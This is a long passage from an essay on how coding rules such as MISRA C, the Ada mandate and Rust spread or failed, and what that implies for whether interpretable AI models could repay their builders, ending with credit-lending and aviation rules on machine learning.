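In 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped down an Oklahoma freeway off-ramp and crashed, seriously injuring its 76-year-old driver and killing her passenger. At the 2013 trial, Bookout v. Toyota, the company argued that the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, according to *Embedded Expert* (2013), a press report on the case. The plaintiffs blamed the electronic throttle and called two software experts.

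One of them, Michael Barr, had spent about 2,000 hours studying Toyota's source code. *Toyota's killer firmware*, a trade article, reports that Barr's group found 80,000 violations of MISRA C. Toyota's internal standard used only 11 of the MISRA C rules, and the code broke five of them. Barr also found recursion, which is a problem for the same reason as in the `read_sensor` example. He calculated that the stack could be 94 percent full before counting any recursive calls. Toyota had told NASA investigators that the figure was 41 percent.

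The other expert, Philip Koopman, focused on the design. Toyota used two chips, but they shared a component that converted voltages into numbers, so one fault could give both chips wrong readings. In the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013), Koopman called this single point of failure a defective design and agreed that it was contrary to MISRA. He was presumably referring to MISRA's broader guidelines for vehicle software, published in 1994, because MISRA C has no rule about duplicate hardware.

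The jury found for the plaintiffs. It awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim and concluded that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard, according to Barr's account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, so no higher court reviewed the verdict.

Barr writes that the jury accepted the software defects as the cause. That's plausible, but he was an expert for the winning side and was inferring the jury's reasoning. Jurors who believed Koopman about the shared component could have reached the same verdict without giving any weight to coding rules. The court didn't rule that carmakers must follow MISRA C, and Safety Research & Strategies (2013) described the rules as accepted but voluntary in a report on the trial. Toyota's much larger settlement of $1.6 billion isn't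 evidence about coding rules either. According to Koopman's (2014) slides on the case, Toyota agreed to it in December 2012, ten months before the trial, to end claims over economic losses such as breach of warranty, and denied those claims.

The case did show manufacturers that a voluntary rule can be used against them in court. About a year after the verdict, Bagnara (2014), whose company sells tools that check for MISRA compliance, gave a lecture on its consequences for the industry, *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability*, at an automotive software workshop. The legal incentive is lopsided, though. Opposing lawyers can count a company's rule violations, but MISRA's own disclaimer warns that compliance doesn't confer immunity from legal obligations.

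### Whether the rules prevent faults

Safety Research & Strategies also cited an industry estimate that every 30 rule violations come with about three minor bugs and one major one. At that rate, Toyota's 80,000 violations would mean 8,000 minor bugs and about 2,700 major ones. Research on real code gives little reason to trust this conversion.

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, studied software that the chip company NXP wrote for a small device that let phones receive television. NXP hadn't used a coding standard on the project, so its developers hadn't already removed the violations. Boogerd and Moonen ran a MISRA C checker on 214 versions of the code and used the project's records to find which lines each bug fix had changed. Bug fixes involved about 17 percent of all lines, so a rule was useful for locating faults only if they involved more than 17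 percent of the lines that broke it.

The code broke 72 of the 141 rules in the 2004 edition. Nine of the 72 were significantly better than chance at identifying lines that a fix later changed, and at least 24 percent of their violations were on such lines. For another 29 rules, none of the violations were.

Nine is a generous count, because the evidence for four of those rules is weak. Each of the four had only two violations, one of which was on a line that a fix changed. Two lines picked at random would include at least one that a fix changed 31 percent of the time.

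Enforcing rules that don't predict faults can also do harm, because any change to a program may introduce a new fault. Boogerd and Moonen took a 15 percent rate for such faults from Adams's 1984 study of IBM software. At that rate, 61 of the 72 rules would fail their test of whether a rule is worth enforcing. They conclude that full compliance might have made the software less reliable, though they didn't observe this, because nobody rewrote the code to comply. Their method also misses some useful warnings, such as a violation on an old line when the programmer fixed the fault by adding a new line next to it.

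Boogerd and Moonen repeated their study on a larger television component in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009). Ten of 88 rules predicted where the faults were, but only one of them had been among the nine in the first study. Three of the ten concerned conversions between numeric types, which an architect on the project already suspected of causing faults. Boogerd and Moonen recommend choosing rules to suit the project, starting with a small set and adding those that prove to predict faults.

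Les Hatton, who had published a smaller subset of C, had already made the argument about harm in *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (Hatton, 2005). Hatton checked about 135,000 lines from seven commercial packages, including an engine management system and a racing car controller, and estimated that the 2004 edition gave about 35 false alarms for every real fault. If programmers correct everything the tool reports, and each correction introduces a new fault with probability *p*, then

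faults afterwards = *p* × (real faults + false alarms)

Hatton found an average of 8 detectable faults per 1,000 lines of commercial C code. With 35 false alarms for each fault, full compliance would require 288 corrections per 1,000 lines. If 15 percent of those corrections introduced a new fault, they would add about 43 faults while removing 8. Full compliance reduces the number of faults only if that rate is below about 2.8 percent. Hatton called both editions of MISRA C "far too noisy to be of any real use" unless companies set the noisiest rules aside.

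The 15 percent figure is probably much too high for this purpose. One of the noisiest rules in Hatton's data requires braces around the body of every `if` statement and loop, and adding them will rarely break anything. But the warning about rewriting old code is sound, and MISRA's compliance rules now also warn that when code has a proven track record, the risk of introducing a defect may outweigh the benefit of making it comply.

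A better defense of MISRA C, made by Bagnara and colleagues, is that its purpose is to prevent errors, not to find bugs in finished code. A company looking for existing bugs can use a tool designed for that. *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023) reports that one such tool, CodeQL, found 709 defects in open-source software for embedded devices, 535 of them relevant to security. MISRA C's ban on recursion, by contrast, lets a tool calculate how much memory the stack needs, a benefit that wouldn't appear in a count of faults per violation. The studies by Hatton and by Boogerd and Moonen therefore leave open whether code has fewer faults when programmers follow the rules from the first line, as MISRA C is meant to be used.

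AI could reduce the work of following the rules, though early results were uneven. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well five chatbots repaired violations of MISRA's rules for C++, a related language, in code they had written. Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot both fixed every violation of one rule. But Meta AI identified only 4 of 21 violations of a second rule, and Copilot fixed only 1 of 7 violations of a third. A separate checker still had to confirm the results.

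### Ten years of compulsory Ada

The US Department of Defense went further than any carmaker and required a whole language, Ada. In the 1970s, the department's software was written in at least 450 languages and dialects, by a widely cited estimate, and often only the original contractor could maintain a system. The department commissioned Ada to replace these languages. Although Ada is not a subset of another language, its compilers catch many mistakes that C compilers let through.

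Ada came out in 1980. In 1983 an undersecretary of defense made it compulsory for new mission-critical software, but support tools were immature and many contracts still went to projects in other languages. A 1987 directive extended the requirement to most of the software that the department bought or wrote. Developers needed a waiver to use another language, and could get one by showing that it would cost less over the system's life.

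Few projects asked for a waiver from the Defense Department's requirement to use Ada. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), which the department had requested, counted 31 waivers since 1992. Yet in 1994 Ada made up only a third of the department's mission-critical code in third-generation languages, the class that includes Ada and C. C made up 22 percent, although it had never been on the approved list. Some of this code was older than the requirement, but the council concluded that many projects had ignored the waiver process or found ways around it.

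Some managers used Ada even where it wasn't cost-effective because they thought asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them. Projects turned down good tools for building user interfaces because the tools didn't produce Ada code. The council also doubted that the officials in charge had the expertise to judge all the waiver requests that full compliance would have generated.

Meanwhile, the commercial software industry had grown enormously, and very little of it used Ada. By one estimate, Ada accounted for 2 percent of computer applications in the United States, and fewer than 5 percent of professional programmers used it. The early compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive. When a new chip came out, a C compiler was usually available first and an Ada compiler often last. Database and operating system vendors typically supplied a C interface, but the Ada interface could arrive months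 or years later and often cost more. Only 6 of the 53 top-ranked computer science programs were known to teach the language.

The National Research Council concluded that Ada gave the Defense Department an advantage in what it called warfighting software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare. There was little commercial software of that kind to buy, and the department already had about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons. For payroll, logistics and office systems, the requirement to use Ada was too broad and often counterproductive, because it kept the department from using commercial products. The evidence for Ada's benefits was limited. The council described it as a mix of incomplete data, anecdotes and expert judgment, and two companies that sold Ada products had representatives on the committee.

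The National Research Council advised the Defense Department to keep the Ada requirement for warfighting software and drop it for everything else. It also advised the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada or give up the requirement altogether. The largest share, $8 million, would pay for tools and technology for warfighting software. Another $3.5 million would go to a central support office and $1.5 million to teaching, with the rest for work such as connecting Ada programs to commercial products. The council put the entire market for Ada compilers and tools at about $200 million a year, so the department would be supplementing an existing industry. At the time, the department was planning to cut its support from $10 million a year to almost nothing by the end of 1997.

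On April 29, 1997, Assistant Secretary of Defense Emmett Paige ended the requirement to use Ada. His memo, *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (Paige, 1997), cited the council's report but went beyond its advice by dropping the requirement for weapons too. Projects could choose Ada or another language on engineering grounds, without needing a waiver. Hamilton, who had taken charge of the department's Ada office in January 1997, looks back on the decision with Pape in *Ada* (Hamilton and Pape, 2017). They call the council's case for continued support compelling.

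### Companies that restrict themselves

Restricted languages have survived even where nobody required them, so compulsion can't be the only reason for their use. In the automotive industry, the practice came before ISO 26262, the standard that recommends it. Ford and Land Rover were writing rules for their own C code before MISRA C existed, and MISRA published its first guidelines for vehicle software more than ten years before work on ISO 26262 began.

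NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory wrote its own coding standard for C. The standard drew heavily on MISRA C, according to *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012* (Bagnara, Barr and Hill, 2020). The laboratory has a clear reason for strict rules, since nobody can reach a spacecraft to restart a crashed computer. Its programmers may not have much choice about following them, because an organization can adopt a language subset voluntarily and still make it compulsory for its staff.

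The chipmaker Nvidia began moving some of its security-critical firmware (the software built into a device) from C to SPARK around 2018, though no law required it. SPARK's restrictions make it practical to prove that a program has no memory errors, and a flaw in firmware can affect every device that contains the chip. Nvidia may also have had commercial reasons, since it sells computers for cars and customers in that market care about the safety standard ISO 26262.

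Nvidia could choose SPARK in part because companies had kept developing its tools after the Ada requirement ended. AdaCore, which makes them, was one of the smaller Ada vendors the National Research Council listed in 1997. The company was built around a free Ada compiler and gained customers in aviation and other industries where failures are expensive.

Coding rules are also common in ordinary firmware. Bagnara, Barr and Hill cite a survey of 1,703 firmware designers in which MISRA C was the most widely used published standard for C. BARR-C was second. It is a less restrictive set of rules from the company of Michael Barr, the expert in the Toyota case. More than 40 percent of respondents followed rules based mainly on MISRA C or BARR-C. The sample wasn't random, and some of those designers presumably had customers who required MISRA C. But BARR-C is meant for all kinds of projects, including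 those that no safety standard covers.

It's sometimes hard to tell whether a project adopts a restricted language by choice or under pressure. Xen is an open-source program that lets several operating systems share one computer. In *MISRA 2012 C Permits* (2021), a message to Xen's safety group, a member passes on MISRA's ready-made justifications for common deviations from its rules. Nobody can order volunteers to follow MISRA C, but a project that wants carmakers to use its software has to be able to satisfy their assessors.

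So restricted subsets can survive without compulsion. Rust, a newer language with strict rules about memory, has also spread without a law requiring it. The laboratory and Nvidia would both bear much of the loss from a failure themselves, and the code they restrict is a small part of what they make. Compulsion matters more when the harm falls on somebody else, as when a supplier's faulty code causes an accident in another company's car.

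### Why some requirements lasted

Contracts for vehicle software still normally require MISRA C, while the Ada requirement lasted ten years. Two cases are too few to establish general laws, but their differences are informative.

MISRA C began with the C code in vehicles and spread only to similar systems in other industries, where programs are fairly small and failures can kill. The Ada requirement was much broader, covering nearly everything from missiles to payroll. The National Research Council thought that it worked for software like that in missiles but did damage when applied to software like payroll.

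Ada's use also depended on whether the department could buy a finished product instead. Nobody sells missile guidance software off the shelf, so the department had to commission it and could choose the language. All the bidders faced the same restriction, so none could undercut the others by ignoring it. For payroll, the department could buy commercial software, and insisting on Ada meant paying more for something that was often worse. The department had been a dominant buyer of software in the 1970s, but by the 1990s it was only a large one, and vendors could neglect its preferred language.

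Requiring a language doesn't guarantee steady funding for its tools. Companies that sell MISRA C checkers have customers in many industries, and MISRA keeps revising the rules. LDRA's *MISRA C 2025* (2025) lists 79 changes to the guidelines in the latest edition, most of them small, and says that LDRA's tool supported the edition on the day of its release. Ada depended on one main customer, and when that customer planned to stop paying for support, the council warned that the tool industry might shrink too much to serve even the weapons already running on Ada.

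Finally, someone must be able to check whether a developer has complied. With MISRA C, reviewers can answer most compliance questions with a tool and the rest from the deviation records. Checking whether a program is written in Ada is just as easy, but the department lacked the expertise to judge whether a project deserved a waiver.

Frontier models differ from engine controllers on most of these points, since they are general-purpose products whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. A checkable rule is the easiest condition to meet. A government could require that at least 99.9 percent of a model's weights be zero, and a short program could verify this by counting the zeros. But most of the MISRA C rules that Boogerd and Moonen tested were easy to check and did not predict where the faults were. A sparse model could likewise pass the count and still have circuits that nobody can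 interpret correctly.

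## Why Rust spread without a law requiring it

Rust is a programming language for low-level software such as operating systems, browsers and firmware, traditionally written in C and C++. Its compiler rejects code that breaks strict rules about memory. No law requires anyone to use Rust, yet Google, Microsoft and the Linux project all write new code in it, and Google reports that using Rust helps its programmers deliver changes faster.

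### How the compiler rules out memory errors

C programmers manage memory by hand. A program requests a block of memory, keeps the block's address in a pointer, and releases the block after use. If the program later follows the old pointer, or writes past the end of a block, it can read or overwrite other data. Attackers often use such errors to take control of a device. Microsoft (2019) estimated that Rust would most likely have prevented 70 percent of the security flaws in its software.

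A chapter of the language's manual, The Rust Book's *References and Borrowing*, uses an example much like this one:

```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let num = &v[2];        // num points to the third number
v.push(4);              // adding a fourth may move the list
println!("{}", num);    // num would point to the old place
```

The list has room for three numbers, so adding a fourth means copying them all to a larger block and freeing the old one. That would leave `num` pointing at freed memory. An equivalent C++ program compiles and may appear to work in testing, but the Rust compiler rejects this program and shows which lines conflict.

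In Rust, every piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the data when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the data through references. The data can have several references that only read it or one that can change it, but not both at once. Here `num` borrows the list for reading until the last line, so the line before it can't change the list. Swapping the last two lines fixes the program.

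Because the compiler checks ownership before the program runs, the rules don't slow the program down, according to The Rust Book's *Understanding Ownership*, though programmers need some time to get used to them. (Often only a running program can detect an attempt to write past the end of a list. Rust checks for that at run time and stops the program.)

### A marked way out

The compiler also rejects some safe programs. Suppose a function splits a list in two and returns a reference to each half, so that the caller can change both. This is safe because the halves don't overlap, but the compiler detects only two changeable references to the same list and rejects the function. The Rust Book's *Unsafe Rust* solves this by putting the offending lines in a block marked `unsafe`. Inside the block, the programmer can do five things that Rust otherwise forbids, such as following a raw pointer, while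 the other checks stay on. If the function first confirms that the split point lies within the list, other programmers can call it without writing `unsafe`.

Without this exception, Rust would have been useless for much of the software that needed it most. An operating system has to control hardware and call existing C code, and the compiler can't check either. Vander Stoep (2025) says in *Rust in Android* that simply banning unsafe code is not workable for Google's phone operating system. The exception is also easy to use. A Rust programmer types one word, which the reviewer can see, whereas a manager who wanted to avoid Ada had to ask officials for a waiver.

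Unsafe blocks show reviewers where to look for memory errors. About 4 percent of Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust are in unsafe blocks, so around 200,000 lines need this scrutiny. An organization can also set stricter rules for unsafe code in its own projects. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI tells developers to avoid unsafe blocks except for a short list of purposes, and to justify each use, much as MISRA C requires for deviations.

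A mistake inside an unsafe block can still affect code outside it. In *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, Microsoft researcher Yechan Bae (2026) reports memory bugs in Rust's core and standard libraries, including some that safe code could trigger. Programmers who never write `unsafe` therefore depend on others to use it correctly.

Some critics refuse to call Rust memory-safe for this reason. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) describes how several of them prefer Fil-C, which compiles existing C and C++ code so that the program stops when it tries to access memory it shouldn't. Fil-C spares a company the rewrite, but it tracks pointers while the program runs and catches an error only when it happens. Fil-C compares to Rust roughly as a wrapper compares to an interpretable architecture.

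### What Google measured

In 2025, memory-safety flaws made up less than 20 percent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share didn't shrink just because other kinds of flaw became more common. Google did this mainly by changing how it wrote new code, and left most of the old C and C++ in place.

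Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for its C and C++. The Rust figure is based on one flaw in an image decoder called CrabbyAVIF, and Google fixed that flaw before any public release. The decoder could write past the end of a block of memory. Android's memory allocator puts protected gaps around large blocks, so the error caused a crash instead of silently corrupting data.

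One flaw is very little evidence for a rate. Treated as a random count, it is compatible with about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines, though even the top of that range is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. The age of the code is a bigger problem for the comparison. People have been searching the C and C++ code for much longer, and the Rust code probably contains flaws that nobody has found yet. But it would need about 5,000 of them to match the rate in C and C++, and the unsafe blocks alone would contain about 200 if they were as error-prone as C. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to doubt that the improvement is very large.

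Google adopted Rust for security and was surprised to find that it also sped up development. Programmers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Rust changes also needed about 20 percent fewer revisions and spent about 25 percent less time in code review.

The comparison covers only Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, which removes some obvious biases. But nobody assigned the work at random. A C++ change is probably more likely to touch old code that many other parts depend on, where any change is riskier, and that could account for part of the gap. Google was also studying a decision it had already made, in its own code, so other companies can't assume they would see savings of the same size.

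### Linux, Microsoft and Amazon

Linux accepted Rust in 2022 as an experiment, to find out whether the language was worth the technical and social trouble. It caused plenty of social trouble. Some maintainers didn't want to keep C code working with a second language, and Wedson Almeida Filho, a leader of the Rust effort, stepped down in 2024, complaining of "nontechnical nonsense". At their 2025 summit, the maintainers ended the experiment and decided to keep Rust. In *rust*, the change that removed the experiment from the kernel's documentation, Ojeda (2025) writes that there is still "a ton of work to do in all areas". One remaining task, according to the Rust Project's *Rust for Linux*, is to build the kernel without relying on unfinished features of the language.

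Microsoft now gives Rust the same internal support as C++, C# and TypeScript, but C++ still dominates its code after decades of development. In the Rust Foundation's *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft*, Microsoft's Victor Ciura says the company is connecting the Rust compiler to the system that generates machine code for C++ on Windows, so that it doesn't have to build every security and debugging feature separately for each language. Amazon chose Rust for Firecracker, software released in 2018 that keeps customers' programs apart on its cloud servers.

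Rust guarantees much less than secure software. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, has replaced basic commands such as `cp` and `rm` with versions written in Rust. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that the Rust versions drew 44 security advisories, none for memory bugs. A bug hunt in Rust packages, published by Openwall (2026), also found crashes, logic errors and inputs that made programs extremely slow.

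### How voluntary it was

Governments have encouraged the change, but mostly after companies had started. In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in five countries urged software makers to plan to move to memory-safe languages. They argued in *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* that safer products would offset some of the upfront cost. By then, Microsoft had been promoting Rust for four years and Linux had accepted it. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) announced a further guide, written with the National Security Agency. The NSA says software producers "should" use it, especially if they supply national security systems, and that they needn't rewrite all their existing code.

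The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to forcing companies to adopt Rust. Adopted in 2024, it makes manufacturers responsible for the security of products with digital components and allows fines for violations. Most of its obligations are due to apply from December 2027. It doesn't prescribe a programming language, so a company can comply while still writing C, but each security flaw could cost the company more. The act came too late to explain why companies first adopted Rust, but it may well affect how quickly others follow, which would make later adoption less voluntary.

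### When AI does the translating

The cost of rewriting old code used to be a strong reason to leave it alone. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, had AI agents translate six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines, each of which runs code in another language. The agents stripped each program down to a minimal version, translated that, then restored one feature at a time, testing at each stage. A translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780, or an average of about 6 to 13 cents a line. People had to step in 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time.

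All six translations passed every test the agents were given, but only 62 to 92 percent of separate tests the agents never saw. Most also ran about 1.3 to 1.5 times slower than the C versions. The memory flaws were gone in the one program where Wang and colleagues put old vulnerabilities back in to check, but a company could hardly ship a replacement that fails so many tests.

Larger projects show the same shift in cost. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, had recurring memory bugs, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. AI agents translated its 535,000 lines from Zig, another low-level language, to Rust in 11 days, Botmonster Tech reports. Willison (2026) puts the price of the AI at about $165,000, or 31 cents a line. Bun didn't have to pay that because Anthropic owns it, as its creator discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner,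 2026). GitHub converted the software behind its coding assistant to Rust, ending up with 800,000 lines, and says a rewrite of that size wasn't affordable before AI agents (Toub, 2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*).

Establishing that the new program works is still expensive. In *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026), translating some simple C projects cost under $3, but each round of running tests and fixing failures typically cost $7 to $37. Smith (2026) draws the same conclusion in *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, based on Anthropic's move of a major service from Python to Rust.

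*ENCRUST* (Sim and Cho, 2026) criticizes some automated translation tools for producing Rust code that is unsafe throughout and so offers no memory-safety guarantee. A company that only counted lines of Rust would miss this problem.

### Whether an interpretable model could repay its builder

Google recovered the cost of Rust itself, because the people who fix Android's flaws and review its code work for the company that chose the language. An AI developer would also benefit from a model that is easier to debug. Suppose it employs 5,000 technical staff at $1 million each a year, and a readable design saves them a quarter of their time. That would be a generous result, since Google's 25 percent saving was in code review alone. The developer gains $1.25 billion a year. If it trains one $1 billion model a year, it breaks even when

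(*k* − 1) × $1 billion = $1.25 billion

so it can afford a training multiplier *k* of up to 2.25, provided that the model costs no more to serve. With a serving bill of $20 billion, an increase of just over 6 percent would use up the entire gain.

Rust's performance penalty is small enough to be worth accepting under this kind of calculation. Even the automatic translations, without hand tuning, mostly ran less than about 1.5 times slower. The training penalties of the ParityTransformer and of weight-sparse transformers are far above 2.25. Steerling-8B's penalty may be small enough, but its concept layer doesn't explain the transformer beneath it. Steerling's remainder looks a little like an unsafe block, since it marks the part of the output that the concepts don't cover. But Rust's compiler has checked the code outside the unsafe blocks, whereas nobody has checked how Steerling arrives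 at its concepts.

The savings are also hard to find so far, because the readable models have shown only a modest practical advantage over prompting and post-hoc tools. Debugging looks more promising, since a sparse circuit revealed why a model miscounts brackets. But tracing circuits by hand is slow, and a developer can get some of the same help from post-hoc tools without changing its model. Better auditing would mainly benefit customers and the public, so it earns the developer money only if somebody pays for it.

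Developers could also try Rust on one component at a time. Linux, Windows and Android kept their C code and added Rust beside it, and Google could learn from a single new library whether the language suited its programmers. A neural network's layers learn to work together during training, so a developer can't replace one with a readable version and expect the rest to work as before. AI developers do train new models regularly, which gives them more chances to start afresh than operating system developers get. But each attempt at frontier scale puts a whole training run at risk, and the developer would discover an unexpected benefit like Google's faster code reviews only after paying for the run.

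Google could measure Rust's benefits fairly soon. It was adding very little Rust to Android in 2022, and by 2024 review times had improved markedly, which Vander Stoep attributes to the team's growing experience. A manager could defend the investment by counting vulnerabilities and changes that had to be undone. Interpretability has no equally trusted measure, given the doubts about its standard tests. A developer could plant faults in a readable model and an ordinary one, and record how long engineers take to find and fix them. A small trial would be affordable, and if the readable model saved engineers a lot of time, that would be the first good commercial argument for building a bigger one.

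## Where regulated industries already restrict which models may be used

Google was free to adopt Rust because it expected to benefit, but outside rules limit how lenders, aircraft makers and carmakers can use machine learning. None of the main rules names an architecture. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons for each refusal. European aviation rules cover how developers trained a model as well as how it performs, and the rules for automated driving mostly concern results.

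### Giving reasons for a refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that denies someone credit must give specific reasons or explain how to get them. "Your score was too low" isn't specific enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the act's regulation, requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the denial.

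The interpretation also suggests a way to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Here is an invented case with a pass mark of 280:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 95 | 120 | −25 |
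| Share of credit limit in use | 40 | 75 | −35 |
| Income | 60 | 62 | −2 |
| Length of residence | 30 | 28 | +2 |
| Total | 225 | 285 | −60 |

The lender would name the share of the credit limit in use and the payment history. These factors are easy to identify because a scorecard is an additive model, so the points for one factor don't depend on the others.

Suppose a different model subtracts 60 points only when an applicant has missed payments and is also close to the credit limit. Fixing either problem would restore all 60 points, so each factor seems to account for the full loss, and the two add up to 120. A lender can simply name both here. When hundreds of inputs interact in larger groups, the lender needs a formula to divide the lost points among them, and different formulas can give different principal reasons.

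The law therefore favors simple models but doesn't require them. It also requires much less than analyzability. A lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason for refusal. A lender can use a model that nobody fully understands, as long as the lender can reliably identify the factors behind each refusal.

Scorecards still dominate much of regulated lending, according to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), but boosted trees with monotone constraints are increasingly standard. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. A monotone constraint is built into the model and might guarantee, for example, that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. It's hard to say how much of this the law caused, since scorecards are also cheap and familiar.

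### What the CFPB has withdrawn and what remains

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied the duty directly to machine learning, telling lenders that they may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is about as close as a US regulator has come to ruling out a kind of model. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders can't tick a reason on the agency's sample form if it isn't the real one.

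The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency's notice, which says that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but that the agency shouldn't enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

The duty to give reasons comes from the act and the regulation themselves, so it survived. In April 2026 the CFPB published a major revision of the regulation, which took effect in July. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* doesn't list the duty among the main changes. The revision did remove disparate impact, the principle that a lending policy can be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. That weakens a different motive for examining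 a model, since a lender has less to fear from unintended bias it never looked for. Two organizations sued over the revision in October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

The CFPB may have restated its view on complex models. In the trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) describes a "Circular 2026-03" from May 2026 that holds lenders to the same duty when they use machine learning. The description is so close to the withdrawn 2022 circular that Liput may have confused the two.

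Bank supervisors have also loosened their guidance. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced joint guidance that replaces the 2011 standards. The OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new joint guidance isn't enforceable and excludes generative AI. The OCC published a separate AI framework later that year, but the campaign group Better Markets complained that it doesn't address models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Some states are moving the other way. From January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that an AI used to refuse them, as Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

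### Rudin's case for simple models

Lenders can tolerate these rules partly because a simple model is often almost as accurate as a complex one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. She argues that when data is organized into meaningful features, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones.

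The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, was equally accurate. The long questionnaire also invites mistakes. If the people filling it in get each entry wrong 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one error is

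1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73 percent

Rudin's second example comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came from seeing what the models were doing, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. The team's most accurate models were sparse ones built this way.

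Credit scoring seems to fit the pattern. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites tests by Dessain and colleagues in which explainable boosting machines performed about as well as XGBoost, a standard opaque method. An explainable boosting machine is an additive model. It fits small trees to one input at a time, each reducing the remaining error, and cycles through the inputs up to ten thousand times. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which would let it solve the puzzle of the two switches.

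Rudin also rejects the usual compromise of keeping the opaque model and explaining it afterwards. An explanation that matches a model's outputs 90 percent of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Even an explanation that always matches them may not describe how the model reached them. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data Rudin worked with, so an explanation could predict a model's outputs well by using race, even though the model never used it. A lender that gave applicants reasons based on such an explanation would be telling them something false.

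The evidence comes from a handful of projects, several of them Rudin's own, so it supports "often" better than "always". Re-arrest and loan default also depend on things no file records, such as a future illness or a lost job. Because so much of the error is irreducible, every reasonable model soon gets close to the limit of achievable accuracy, and a more complex one has little left to gain.

### Why the argument doesn't carry over to language

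The condition about meaningful features matters most. People have already reduced a person's finances to a few named columns by the time a credit file reaches a model, whereas text doesn't come with such columns.

Suppose an additive model scores reviews, with a positive total meaning favorable. It gives "good" 2 points, "bad" −2 and "not" some fixed number *n*. "Not good" should come out negative, which requires *n* to be below −2, but "not bad" should come out positive, which requires *n* to be above 2, so no value works. Adding a term for each pair of words would fix this example, but the meaning of a paragraph can depend on dozens of words at once, some of them far apart. A large part of what a language model's layers do is work out useful features from raw text, and nobody knows how to write that part down.

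Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision but argues that designers can still build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. The experiments on language models are consistent with a similarly limited claim, since Steerling's concept layer may add little overhead, while readable circuits still add a great deal.

### Freezing a model before it flies

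Aviation authorities usually approve software using DO-178C, which relies on tracing each piece of code back to a requirement. A neural network's weights can't be traced this way, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. EASA described it first in guidance papers and then, in November 2025, in its first formal proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

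Learning assurance shifts scrutiny from the code to the process that produced it. The developer first defines the conditions in which the system will operate, such as altitudes, weather and lighting. It then has to show that the training data covers them, keep separate data for testing, and measure how much the trained model's outputs change when its inputs change slightly. Finally, the developer checks that the version installed on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one it tested.

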